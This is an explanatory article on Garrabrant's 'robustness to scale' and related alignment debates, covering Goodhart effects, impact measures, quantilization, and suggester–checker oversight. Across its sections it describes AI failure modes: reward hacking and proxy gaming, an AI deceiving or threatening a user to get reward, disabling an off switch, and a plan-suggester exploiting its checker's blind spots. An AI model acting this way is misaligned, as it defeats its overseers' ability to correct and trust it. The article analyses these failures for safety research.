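# Robustness to scale: whether AI alignment schemes survive changes in capability

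## Garrabrant's 2018 post and its three kinds of robustness

A plan for making an AI system safe is robust to scale if it keeps working, or at least fails without serious harm, when the AI turns out to be more or less capable than the designers assumed, or when one part of the AI becomes more capable than another. Scott Garrabrant, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, named this property "robustness to scale" in a two-page February 2018 post on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early writing about AI safety appeared.

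An alignment scheme is a proposed method for making an AI system do what its designers or users want. Capability is how well a system can find and carry out ways of achieving an objective. The "scale" in Garrabrant's title refers to capability, and only indirectly to the size of a model or its training run. Nobody knows how to write down everything that people want, so a scheme usually relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in that designers train or tell the AI to optimize. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers might train its support chatbot to collect five-star ratings.

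The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a proxy tends to stop tracking the true goal once somebody optimizes it hard. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a mild form and a severe form. In the mild form, a coach who drafts a basketball team on height alone will probably get better players than a random draw would give, but worse ones than he would predict from their height. In the severe form, called extremal Goodhart, strong optimization pushes a system outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Weak optimization may not reveal this problem beforehand, so a proxy that is harmless when a weak AI optimizes it can be dangerous when a strong AI does.

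In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) wants people who propose alignment schemes to check what happens to their schemes as capability changes. He writes that the post is meant "to communicate, not to persuade", and he allows that people may decide to build an AI that lacks this robustness, but he thinks they should at least do so knowingly. He is very worried about schemes that do not seem strongly robust, partly because he expects capability to change a lot and quickly. He also thinks robustness is very hard to achieve, so people may end up relying on fragile systems and taking care not to push them too far.

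### Scaling up

A scheme is robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the AI being too weak to break it. In one of Garrabrant's two examples of failure, the designers expect the AI to do a task in a particular way, but it becomes capable enough to find a disastrous way that nobody thought of.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, describes in *Unforeseen maximum* a real proposal that he believes would have gone wrong like this. At a conference in 2009, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing its sensory data, meaning how much more briefly it could describe its observations as it learned. Schmidhuber expected such an AI to do science and make art, since both reveal patterns. Yudkowsky objected in the question period that the AI could score far higher by building devices that encrypt long, monotonous strings of 1s and 0s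 and later reveal the key. The data would look random until the key arrived and would then compress to almost nothing, so the AI would get an enormous score for something worthless.

In Garrabrant's other example, the designers reward the AI for one thing and restrict its options so that the best remaining way to get the reward has a side effect they want. Suppose a school rewards a tutoring AI for exam results and locks the exam papers away, so that the best way to raise the results is to teach. The AI will keep teaching only as long as it cannot get at the papers.

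Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from a wiki on alignment, follows a similar failure through many rounds. An AI whose objective is human happiness at first tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As its understanding grows, it starts planning to give people heroin, and the programmers penalize this by 100 points. After the next gain in capability, the AI turns to cocaine, and when they penalize every prohibited drug, it plans to invent a new one. Later it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign. Each patch works until capability rises again, and by the final rise the programmers can no longer edit the AI against its will.

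The article also states the pattern in symbols, with *U<sub>i</sub>* for the AI's objective in round *i* and *X<sub>i</sub>* for its best available plan. The programmers dislike *X<sub>i</sub>* and add a penalty term *P<sub>i</sub>*, giving a new objective *U<sub>i+1</sub>*. When the AI's options next expand, the best plan under *U<sub>i+1</sub>* is a close variant of *X<sub>i</sub>* that narrowly avoids *P<sub>i</sub>*. This requires a setting with too many variants for anyone to list. In tic-tac-toe, one can forbid the center square and verify that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can do that for every way of making a brain happy.

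A small example with invented numbers shows why such failures can happen without warning. An AI has three possible plans, each with a difficulty, a score on the proxy and a true value to the people it serves.

| Plan | Difficulty | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 12 | −50 |

An AI of capability *c* can find every plan of difficulty *c* or less, and it carries out the one with the highest proxy score. At capability 1 or 2 it picks A. From 3 to 5 it picks B, which is better for its users. The proxy and the true value agree exactly up to this point, so testing at these levels would not reveal a problem. At capability 6 the AI picks C, which raises the proxy score from 9 to 12 but lowers the true value from 9 to −50. Raising *c* only adds plans to choose from, so the best proxy score can never fall, but the true value of the chosen plan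 can.

Garrabrant suggests looking for this in advance by considering what would happen if the thing the AI optimizes for were actually maximized. In the example, this maximization check means ignoring the difficulty column. Plan C then wins by 12 to 9, so the designers learn before building anything that their scheme is safe only below capability 6.

Real designers have no such table, and C is the sort of plan that people fail to think of. An older version of the check partly avoids this problem. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If they predict that it might then act destructively, they should treat that as a bug, whether or not they expect it to have such power. A designer can apply this test without knowing what plan C is, by looking for places where the safety argument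 assumes that the AI *cannot* know or do something. Yudkowsky's example is a scheme in which programmers watch for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button, which assumes that no gain will come faster than they can react. His alternative is an AI that detects its own new capabilities and pauses until somebody approves their use.

### Scaling down

A scheme is robust to scaling down if it does not depend on the AI being highly capable. Garrabrant hopes a weakened system will fail gracefully, becoming less useful but doing no serious harm, though he does not expect it to keep working. Commenting on the post a few years later, Adam Shimi summarized this condition and the previous one by asking whether a scheme breaks when the AI optimizes perfectly, and whether it works *only* when the AI optimizes perfectly.

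Garrabrant's example is an AI that predicts humans and uses the predictions to decide what to do. If its predictions are perfect, it takes only actions those humans would approve of. A weaker version mispredicts some of the humans, and the errors may multiply if the design combines many predicted humans, for instance by having one simulated adviser consult the next.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that a decision depends on a chain of 50 predictions, all of which must be right, and that their errors are independent. If each prediction is right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right with probability 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60%. At 90% accuracy, the probability is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. A predictor with 90% accuracy would count as good for most purposes, but here it makes an average of five errors per decision.

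In Garrabrant's example, the AI still acts when the chain breaks, and it can end up optimizing for what looks like a random goal. The low success rate would be tolerable if the AI did nothing in those cases. Demski and Garrabrant raise the same worry about an AI that is safe if it learns human values very precisely but drifts further from them as its approximation gets rougher. Having such a system stop and ask a person whenever it is unsure could make it fail more gracefully, but a weaker system may also be worse at recognizing when it should be unsure.

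A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* gave the everyday example of a guard dog that bites an intruder whom a human would have recognized as a police officer by the uniform. The dog is worse than a human at judging what its owner wants, and it does not fail gracefully. Owners deal with this by teaching the dog about police or by keeping it on a leash until a human approves. The commenter thought that more capable systems, or people, might similarly restrain a weak AI and check its actions first.

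### Relative scale

The third kind is robustness to relative scale, which means that a scheme does not depend on the AI's subsystems being similarly capable. Garrabrant thinks the problem is easiest to see where subsystems work against each other. For example, one part of an AI might suggest plans while another checks them for problems. If only the first part improves, it may find plans that exploit the second part's weaknesses.

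Suppose the checker misses 1% of flawed plans and, for now, that it misses them at random. If the suggester submits 10 flawed plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%. If it submits 500, the chance is about 99%. The risk rises because the suggester has become more productive, even though the checker is as good as before. If the suggester submitted 1,000 flawed plans, a hundred times the original 10, the checker would have to miss a hundred times less often, or one in 10,000, to bring the risk back to about 10%.

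Even this overstates the checker's reliability, because the 1% figure describes flawed plans that weren't chosen to fool the checker. A suggester that searches for the checker's blind spots may need only one attempt. Demski and Garrabrant classify such cases as adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent intelligently manipulates the proxy, here the checker's approval. They point out that this form is particularly hard to observe at low levels of optimization, so a low error rate in early tests is weak evidence of how the checker will perform against a stronger suggester.

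Garrabrant wrote about parts of a single AI system. Other people later applied the idea to separate models, such as an overseer and the model it oversees. Capabilities can easily be compared in the same way there, but designers have different ways to control the capabilities of two separate models than those of two parts that develop inside one system.

### The restatement in *Embedded Agency*

Garrabrant and his MIRI colleague Abram Demski returned to the three conditions in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what researchers do not understand about agents that are part of the world they act on. Such an agent is made of parts that can work against each other, so the survey gives most weight to relative scale.

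Its example comes from ordinary machine learning. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. A generator produces fake images, for example, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The generator learns from how well its fakes fool the discriminator. If the discriminator becomes too strong too early, it rejects every fake with full confidence, and training stalls because the generator gets no information about which changes would help. The problem therefore occurs in ordinary systems too, but a stalled GAN wastes little more than a training run, while a suggester that becomes stronger than its verifier can get a harmful plan carried out.

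Demski and Garrabrant also sketch an agent with two inner parts. One wants only accurate beliefs, and the other uses those beliefs to track how well it is achieving its goals. If the goal-seeking part becomes much more capable, it may find it easier to fool the belief-forming part than to change the world. Demski and Garrabrant call this design a straw man, because real systems do not divide neatly into agents. They think the problem gets harder when nobody designed the subsystems. A powerful search for good solutions may turn up a solution that is itself an optimizer with its own objective. Engineers can try to match the strength of two parts they have built, but they have no obvious way to do this for a part they do not know about.

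The survey treats a lack of robustness as less serious than the original post does. A proposal without robustness may still be viable, but whoever makes it needs "strong reason to think you're at the right scale". Similarly, an agent should not rely on outsmarting its own intelligent parts without a strong account of why it always can.

The survey's discussion of quantilization gives some idea of what such a reason could look like. Jessica Taylor proposed this method in 2015 as a way to optimize, but not too hard. The designers start from a collection of plans that they trust on the whole, meaning that the proxy's average error across the collection is below some number *c*. The AI then picks at random from the top fraction *f* of those plans, as ranked by the proxy, instead of taking the best one. Even if all the error is in that top fraction, the proxy overestimates the chosen plan by at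 most *c/f* on average. If *c* is 0.1 points, the bound is 10 points when the AI picks from the top 1% and 100 points when it picks from the top 0.1%.

This scheme has a stated operating range, and Demski and Garrabrant find it appealing but risky. Somebody has to supply the trusted collection and estimate *c*. Adjusting *f* to optimize harder seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly all at once. Users of a quantilizer are in much the same position as the people who watched the AI in the earlier table move from plan A to plan B.

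### Reception

LessWrong's moderators curated the post, which is how the site recommends posts to all its readers. In January 2020 the site published the results of a vote on the best posts of 2018. *Robustness to Scale* came sixth among the 20 posts about AI and tied for fifteenth among all 75. There were 59 voters, and typically about 17 of them voted on any one post, so a few voters with strong opinions could have moved it several places.

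Praise for the post was mostly for its vocabulary. Buck Shlegeris wrote that he used the terms all the time. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI associate, valued the post as a contribution to a common language for discussing AI risk. Oliver Habryka said that asking how robust a design is to various ways of scaling up had become one of his standard tools for judging alignment proposals. Some commenters doubted whether all three conditions deserve equal weight. In July 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Robustness to Scaling Down More Important Than I Thought*, a post whose author admitted to having missed the point of scaling down until quite recently.

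Garrabrant mainly added the grouping and the names, since some of the ideas were already known. One reader, Vaniver, already had the concept and thought the post was useful because it gave people a way to refer to ideas that had been circulating in conversation. Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, which *Embedded Agency* cites for the maximization check, is also older than the post. The grouping and names helped at least one commenter, who had never thought of scaling down or relative scale as things to watch. Another replied that machine learning researchers think about those two more often than about scaling up, because they encounter them more often.

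*Robustness to Scale* was one of several posts that won Garrabrant the $4,000 second prize in the second round of the AI Alignment Prize, which was funded by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. The round drew 37 entries, and the judges considered each of Garrabrant's winning posts a small but noticeable step forward (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). He had entered it with three others in the comments under Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, and the organizers accepted all four. By his account, it was the one readers had given the most votes and the one he thought least of. One reader who had voted for it explained that it was easier to endorse because it gave no advice and only set out concepts.

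## The case that a scheme must survive large changes in capability

Garrabrant worries about fragile schemes partly because he feels that AI is still "very early on a logistic capabilities curve". A logistic curve rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off as it approaches a ceiling. If he is right, most of the rise in capability is still to come.

Suppose capability, in invented units, starts at 1, has a ceiling of 1,000, and doubles every year while it is far below that ceiling. It reaches about 31 after five years, 506 after ten and 970 after fifteen. Designers who tested a scheme throughout the first five years would have covered about 3% of the range, and capability would rise by about 16 times as much over the next five.

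Garrabrant therefore expects people to build scaled-up versions of today's systems, as well as partly scaled-up ones, so how a scheme behaves at high capability is a practical question. The scheme also has to work at every level along the way, since one that is safe in a weak AI and in a perfect one could still fail in between. The argument assumes that the limit on capability is far above present systems and that the period of fastest growth will be too short for people to replace their schemes. Garrabrant offers the first assumption as a feeling and does not discuss the second.

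Vaniver, one of the post's early readers, gave robustness to scale as one of the main reasons alignment work "should be front-loaded", with much of it done early. If a scheme must already work when capability jumps, research that starts after the jump comes too late.

### Scalable methods

Paul Christiano had set a similar standard in his essay *Scalable AI control*. "AI control" was his term for what most writers now call alignment. Arbital's copy of the essay is undated, but it belongs to his AI control blog, whose index he last edited in February 2016, so it is probably about two years older than Garrabrant's post.

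Christiano calls a method scalable if it will keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. A method that needs a steady supply of new inventions to keep up does not qualify. In a companion essay on Arbital, *A possible stance for AI control research*, he contrasts scalable methods with those that become "increasingly unstable or unwieldy" as AI improves.

Christiano credited MIRI with a way of checking for this. Many AI systems learn by optimizing an objective that people define through feedback, such as rewards. The check is to imagine such a system improving until it picks whatever output earns the most reward, and to ask whether the safety method relied on the system being worse at optimizing. He considered this way of thinking distinctive to MIRI and "a great aspect of their methodology".

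His first example of a method that fails is a learning system whose user asks for things and presses a reward button when the system delivers them. This works while the user can judge the results. Once the system is a world-class party planner and the user is not, it gets more reward by producing plans that look good to the user than by producing good ones. It may also find that it can deceive or threaten the user into pressing the button. It could still use its full skill for its own ends, however, and would throw the most profitable party it could if its income depended on parties.

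The second example is a car that learns to copy a human driver. When the car ahead brakes, a human takes hundreds of milliseconds to react, and a perfect imitator copies that delay. At 30 meters per second, a car travels nine meters during a 300-millisecond delay. A better learning algorithm only copies the delay more accurately. But a system that works out for itself how to avoid crashes and arrive quickly can improve on the human.

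The imitating car does not become dangerous as AI improves, so it passes Garrabrant's test for scaling up. It fails Christiano's test because he wants to minimize the gap between how well AI can serve human values and how well it can serve other ends. A safe method also widens this gap if it falls behind as AI improves, and people who want better driving then have a reason to switch to a less safe one.

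Christiano held to this standard even though he guessed at the time that things would turn out fine if people did nothing special about alignment. He thought they would learn to build AI that does what they want by the time they could build AI that does much at all. He compared himself to an engineer working on the safety of next year's car, who keeps working even though the finished car will surely include every reasonable precaution.

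### Designing for unlimited power

Yudkowsky's omnipotence test is whether an AI would stay safe if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. The argument for the test doesn't depend on capability rising quickly. He compares a design that fails it to rocket software that would crash and blow up the engines if four planets aligned. NASA engineers would fix that bug even if the planets weren't due to align for a hundred years, because it shows that the program mishandles some general case. An AI that would hurt people if it could find a way has a similar bug. Its designers have set up a search for ways to do harm, and he thinks they should use the computing power for something else even if they expect the search to find nothing.

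Yudkowsky wants barriers that depend on estimates of an AI's limits to be a second line of defense. For example, designers might put the hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case an AI designed not to seek outside contact starts seeking it. The cage works only if they have guessed the AI's abilities correctly. As the first line of defense, he suggests that users approve narrow kinds of plans instead of forbidding bad ones. When capability rises, the AI then leaves its new options alone until somebody approves them. The programmers who kept banning drugs were forbidding bad plans, and each rise in capability gave their AI options that no ban covered.

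The omnipotence test strengthens the whole AI at once. A commenter later pointed out that scaling down complements this test, because one can weaken a single part and ask whether the others would take advantage of its weakness. The weakened part might even be human civilization, if one thinks of it as the part that holds the values the AI should serve. The commenter then suggested imagining that a capable adversary controls one part.

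### Impact measures

Within months of Garrabrant's post, people were using his vocabulary to judge specific proposals, including some for limiting an AI's side effects. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its path, because the vase doesn't affect its reward. An impact measure scores how much an AI changes the world, so that designers can penalize large changes. If this works, an AI with a badly chosen goal does only a little harm.

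In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) proposed a scheme called whitelisting. The designers show the AI examples of acceptable changes, and it receives a penalty for any other change. The AI assigns probabilities to what each object is, and the penalty grows with how much probability an action shifts, for example from "vase" to "broken vase". Turner tested this in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, which are simple simulated rooms. An ordinary learning agent broke over 80 vases, while the whitelisting agent completed every level without side effects at reasonable levels of sensor noise.

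Turner thought that whitelisting would help in the short and medium term but doubted its robustness to scale, and listed ways it could fail. An AI could make a forbidden change so slowly that the measure would filter it out as noise. An AI that came to see a tiled floor as many separate tiles might no longer count removing tiles as breaking the floor. He worried most about "clinginess". The penalty also covers changes that other people cause, so the AI has a reason to prevent those changes, and the easiest way may be to lock every relevant object in some kind of protected stasis.

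Abram Demski replied in the comments that whitelisting might suit housecleaning robots but would probably stop helping at some point between that level of capability and superintelligence. Clinginess is a nuisance in a cleaning robot, but it might lead a superintelligence to take over everything within reach to install impact-reducing measures. Demski thought that a good safeguard should at least not misalign an AI that was already aligned, and that whitelisting fails this test. Demski also feared that many such fixes for weak systems would lead people to think that installing them was caution enough.

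Turner answered that most safety research is incremental. He also thought that showing people how a promising fix fails at scale might draw them toward the harder problem. Demski agreed that research has to be incremental, and would not have objected if Turner had presented whitelisting as an interesting idea that doesn't work. Both expected whitelisting to fail in a very capable AI, but they disagreed about whether to recommend it for weaker ones in the meantime.

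Three months later, Turner (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, proposed attainable utility preservation, or AUP, with much stronger systems in mind. AUP ignores which objects change and looks at what the AI could achieve afterwards. It uses a collection of possible goals, each of which scores outcomes from 0 to 1. For a goal *u*, let *Q<sub>u</sub>*(*a*) be the best score the AI could expect to reach after taking action *a*, and *Q<sub>u</sub>*(∅) the best it could expect after doing nothing. In simplified form, the penalty is

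penalty(*a*) = average over all *u* of |*Q<sub>u</sub>*(*a*) − *Q<sub>u</sub>*(∅)| ÷ (*N* × *c*)

Here *c* is the average change from a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip, and *N* is a budget that the designers choose. The AI maximizes the score for its own goal minus the penalties. Gains and losses in ability both count, so the AI is penalized for acquiring power as well as for using up resources that would be needed for other goals.

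Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 0.001 and *N* is 10. An action that changes the attainable scores by 0.004 on average has a penalty of 0.4, so the AI takes it only if doing so raises its own score by more than 0.4. Now suppose the AI expects somebody to switch it off. It can achieve 0 on every goal if it does nothing and 0.5 on average if it disables the switch, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 0.5 ÷ 0.01, or 50. Its own score can never exceed 1, so disabling the switch is never worthwhile.

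Turner checked AUP against both the omnipotence test and robustness to scale. An omnipotent AI could undo anything, so even the reference action would have no impact and *c* would be zero. A special rule for that case gives every action a prohibitive penalty, so the AI does nothing, a result Turner called trivial. He also expected an AI with a solar system's worth of computing hardware to keep about the same impact budget, though it might make several times as many paperclips within that budget.

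He expected AUP to be *less* robust in weaker systems, which would probably not model how their abilities to achieve different goals are connected. An AI that does not model an off switch as mattering for nearly every goal will compute too small a penalty for disabling it. Turner thought AUP would become fully robust sometime before human level, but this was a conjecture, since his experiments used small grid worlds. He also listed several known ways to game the penalty, such as delaying an impact until after the period AUP measures. He hoped a further check on the AI's plans would rule these out.

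One commenter made the more basic objection that a measure can be safe at every level of capability because it prevents the AI from doing anything. Suppose the AI can score at most 1 on its goal, and scores 0 by doing nothing. If every other action carries a penalty of 2, the AI will provably do nothing, however capable it is. The commenter argued that this useless penalty met nearly all of Turner's published requirements for impact measures, and suspected that AUP might have a similar problem. For example, if almost every useful action made people slightly more likely to switch the AI off, AUP might forbid all of those actions. The commenter doubted that any measure could prevent every catastrophe and still permit useful work without relying on human values.

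Turner replied that nobody had yet named a goal that AUP could not pursue in some low-impact way. AUP rules out certain methods of reaching a goal, so a goal becomes unreachable only if no other method exists. The reply is fair, but it leaves open how much useful work an AI could do with the permitted methods, which the grid worlds could not show. An AI that does nothing can easily be robust to scaling up, so demanding robustness means little unless the scheme must also stay useful, as Christiano's definition of scalable requires.

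### Claims that one subproblem is enough

In Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), Adam Shimi applies the idea of scaling down to reductions, which are arguments that solving one subproblem would solve alignment as a whole. These arguments often assume a perfect solution to the subproblem, and Shimi asks how much of the argument still holds if the solution is merely good. He had previously thought that scaling down was a criticism only of schemes that work in the limit of perfect AI, and that nobody was close to having such a scheme.

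Shimi starts with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Some researchers have argued that if people could see and understand everything an AI thinks, they could catch every problem before it did harm, perhaps with a constantly running automatic supervisor. Shimi grants this for the sake of argument. But if the tools explain most of the network and miss something relevant to alignment, nobody can conclude that the AI is safe, because the part they miss may contain a dangerous plan. He still wants people to do interpretability research, alongside other work.

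Shimi also criticizes the idea that aligning one AI with one person is enough. Defenders of this reduction say that people can leave the hard case, a world of many AIs and many people with conflicting wishes, to an AI they have already aligned, which would handle it better than they could. Shimi replies that this AI would have to know and pursue what its user would want after ideal reflection. An AI that does what its user asks without killing anybody would be a great achievement, and he thinks it will probably come long before the more ambitious kind, but it would not be enough for the reduction. He adds that most defenders of the reduction he has seen work mainly on the modest kind because it is more tractable.

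A commenter objected that Shimi had changed the test. Garrabrant weakened the AI, while Shimi weakened the alignment scheme, and it is hard to see how any scheme could survive being flawed. Shimi agreed that there was a difference. In Garrabrant's example, the AI carries out the scheme by predicting humans, so a flaw in the AI is also a flaw in the scheme, and Shimi had extended this to schemes that people carry out. He was arguing that these reductions need an especially ambitious solution, and that the reasons to expect one are not strong enough to justify neglecting everything else. He did not mean that a flawed scheme should still work. Shimi's version is therefore most useful against claims that one line of research is sufficient. It is little help in choosing between two schemes, since both will fail if people carry them out badly enough.

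### A recent statement of the view

MIRI's *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) gives a more pessimistic version of the case. It argues that many goals are safe at lower levels of capability but dangerous once an AI can pursue them to the maximum, because developers cannot foresee the strategies a superhuman AI will find. Its example of a proxy that failed in this way is the evolved human taste for sweet and fatty food, which led people to good nutrition until they had the technology to invent junk food.

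They also doubt that developers can choose an AI's goal. Training rewards behavior, and the AI may end up with a different goal that produced the same behavior during training. This undermines Garrabrant's maximization check, because designers can run it on the goal they intended and still learn nothing about the goal the AI has.

MIRI also does not expect tests on weaker systems to reveal the problem. It argues that many of the difficulties do not naturally appear at capability levels where failure is harmless, so developers may have to solve them on the first attempt that matters. The essay compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse great power. It also cites Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. MIRI concludes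 that the world should halt progress toward superintelligence until people know how to align it. If the argument is right, good behavior in today's systems is weak evidence about much stronger ones, but it is then also hard to say what observation of today's systems would count against MIRI's view.

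## The case that working over a known range is enough

MIRI's argument mostly rules out schemes that work only up to some level of capability. Others think such a scheme is good enough if its users know that level and can tell when they are approaching it. Google DeepMind takes this view in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its plan for making advanced AI safe. One of the plan's core assumptions is "approximate continuity", meaning roughly that general capability will not jump after a small increase in computing power, data or research effort. If so, developers can test their safety methods on each new system and catch mistaken assumptions that only appear as capability rises. DeepMind concludes that its methods do not need to work for arbitrarily capable AI.

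The plan still requires foresight, and wider safety margins when improvements are harder to predict. Suppose a company has tested a method up to 100 points on a capability scale and has good reason to trust it up to 120. If every past doubling of computing power added between 8 and 12 points, the company can double again and test the result. If past doublings added between 2 and 30 points, the next system may score above 120, so the company needs a smaller increase in computing power or a better method.

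DeepMind makes no assumption about how fast progress will be in calendar time, because AI may accelerate its own development. Even if each step in capability is small, as the plan assumes, the next could arrive before anyone has finished testing the last.

### Measuring capability

One early commenter on *Robustness to Scale* thought that measurement could remove most of the worry about scaling down. If people can verify that a component performs well above the level at which the whole system would fail, what would happen below that level matters little. In the earlier example of a decision that depends on 50 predictions, a predictor that is right 99.9% of the time gets all 50 right about 95% of the time. Designers who had measured that accuracy could stop worrying about how the system behaves at 90%. But they would have to measure it on the kinds of people and questions the AI will deal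 with in use, since a predictor can be much worse on unfamiliar ones.

The same commenter was ambivalent about relative scale, because people can often get strong evidence about how capable two components are compared with each other. The commenter's own scheme was an extreme case. A neural network is trained through a very large number of gradient updates, which are small adjustments to its internal numbers meant to improve its score. The scheme probably had to assume only that a model after *N* + 1 updates is not much better than the same model after *N*. If so, an overseer one update behind the model it oversees would never be much less capable than that model.

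Another commenter replied that the two models may be playing different sides of an asymmetric game, and training may improve one side faster than the other. Let *s<sub>N</sub>* be the model's skill at suggesting plans after *N* updates, and *v<sub>N</sub>* its skill at finding flaws in them, on a common scale. The overseer's disadvantage is

*s<sub>N+1</sub>* − *v<sub>N</sub>* = (*s<sub>N+1</sub>* − *s<sub>N</sub>*) + (*s<sub>N</sub>* − *v<sub>N</sub>*)

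The assumption keeps the first bracket small but puts no limit on the second. Suppose both skills start at zero, and each update adds 0.002 to suggesting and 0.001 to checking. A single update changes little, but after 100,000 updates the model scores 200 at suggesting and 100 at checking.

The critic argued that the assumption is too weak if it compares the two models at the same task, and too strong to take for granted if it compares one model's ability to suggest with the other's ability to check. The respondent conceded that asymmetric games are the interesting case and that such a weak assumption is rarely enough. Garrabrant's suggester and verifier play an asymmetric game. Measurement can still help there, but people have to measure each part at its own job and keep doing so during training.

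A known range can also be a condition rather than a level of capability. One commenter had designed "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, and considered them robust to scale as long as they stay boxed, meaning cut off from other ways of influencing the world. Yudkowsky's omnipotence test would reject the design because it fails if the box fails. The commenter's defense was that users at least know where to look for problems.

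### Whether the parts of an AI drift apart

In his comment on Garrabrant's post, Shimi also doubted that relative scale was as fundamental as the other two conditions. He saw no general reason to expect an AI's components to differ much in power, especially in adversarial training, which trains both sides by the same approach. He still thought the question was worth asking, since some proposals might depend on the answer. Adversarial training is a weak example, because the two networks in a GAN are trained in much the same way and keeping them balanced is still a familiar practical problem.

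Another reason for doubt is that unequal parts need not be dangerous. Readers raised this in 2018 in comments on *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), the installment of *Embedded Agency* about conflicts between an agent's parts. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the argument assumed that every part pursues a long-term goal. A part could instead have limited time, a restricted set of actions, or only ordinary strategies to choose from. For example, when Shah writes a post, he tries to write a good one without thinking about how it serves his wider goals, but he does not recheck every word or compress every sentence as much as possible. He suggested this might be because such an unusual strategy would make him stop and consult his wider goals, or because the goal of writing a good post comes with a time limit.

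Shah also had a smaller objection to the imagined agent whose goal-seeking part fools its belief-forming part. In that design, the belief-forming part cannot observe the agent's actions. Shah thought that if it could, it could easily distinguish self-deception from real success.

Garrabrant did not reply to Shah, but his answer to another reader, Pattern, bears on the same point. Pattern had asked how a belief-forming part could be *too* strong. Garrabrant imagined one that is superintelligent and wants its map of the world to be accurate. It might first make the map slightly less accurate to trick the rest of the agent into giving it more control, then use that control to make the world more predictable, for instance by destroying everything surprising.

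He added that nobody would give a belief-forming part such an open-ended goal. Designers would more likely ask for a map that is better than any other in some limited class, or better than any slightly altered version of itself. But at small scales, a part whose goal is the best map by any means behaves like one with the limited goal, so designers searching for the limited kind might find the open-ended kind instead. Shah's limits therefore protect against this only if designers can tell whether a part has them. However, Garrabrant called the whole story "pretty unrealistic" and thought an AI was much more likely to go off in some random direction than to be taken over by a part its programmers had put there.

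David Manheim gave Pattern two more everyday cases. A self-driving car may be unsure whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour usually injures or usually kills, but it should not run the experiment. A medical AI should not keep giving patients a treatment of unknown effect just to learn what it does. In both cases, a part of the system that pursues only knowledge does harm if nothing else in the system can overrule it, even if it deceives nobody.

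The commenter nostalgebraist, who built machine learning models at work, argued that engineers already handle many Goodhart problems without any advance in philosophy. They can often limit the damage from outside the model. One of nostalgebraist's models could only choose which items from a list to show a user. If a superhuman AI replaced it but had the same output channel, not much could go wrong. With a list of 20 items, the AI would have about a million possible selections, and if people had checked that every item was harmless, the worst selection would merely be unhelpful.

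Manheim objected that the problem starts when people cannot give the subsystem the full objective, regardless of how smart the subsystem is. Statisticians can correct for the mild form of Goodhart's law in the basketball example, but only once the goal is well defined. The remedies for the other forms have drawbacks, and he considered the adversarial form much worse.

A narrow channel does not give the subsystem the right goal, but it can keep a wrong goal from doing much harm. The list-picker may pass Garrabrant's test for scaling up, because its safety does not depend on the AI being weak. But few valuable jobs can be done through such a channel. An AI that designs drugs or writes software has to produce outputs that people cannot check one by one beforehand.

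### Scaling to handle what?

The demand for robustness is also hard to define. In *Scalable AI control*, as copied on Arbital, Christiano wrote that there is "no unified spectrum" of capability along which AI steadily advances, so calling a method "scalable" requires specifying which kind of progress it can handle. He started with simple, foreseeable kinds, such as faster computers, better optimization, and richer classes of models that are easier to optimize over. Researchers could later add techniques that were still impractical, and eventually developments nobody had predicted, but he thought the foreseeable kinds were hard enough for now.

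His own version of the check considers a system that gets better and better at earning reward. It assumes that reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, will remain the dominant way of building AI, which he considered plausible but unlikely. It also assumes that people will make no progress in designing rewards, which he considered implausible. He made both assumptions to isolate the problem of designing rewards, not as a forecast.

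Christiano did not expect a method to carry over unchanged to very different future systems. He would have been happy with one that made each new system 1% harder to deploy, or one that took a constant amount of work to apply to each new problem. Suppose adapting a safety method always takes 10 person-years, while building successive generations of AI takes 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The adaptation work then falls from 10% of the building work to 0.1%. He wanted to rule out methods that rely on new inventions or need an amount of work that is unknown or large compared with AI research as a whole. His standard therefore lies between Yudkowsky's test and DeepMind's plan.

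Some comments on Garrabrant's post made similar points. One noted that alignment could break when any of many properties of an AI or its environment changes, so the hard part is deciding which of them deserve attention. Another, drawing on complex systems research, warned that properties said to be the same at every scale usually hold over only some orders of magnitude. A coastline, for instance, looks similarly jagged on a map of a country and on a map of a bay, but not under a microscope.

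If every real scheme has a limited range, nobody can fault a scheme just for having limits. But one that has worked over three orders of magnitude may still fail in the fourth, which is why *Embedded Agency* says we need a strong reason to believe that the system is at the right scale.

### A smaller goal

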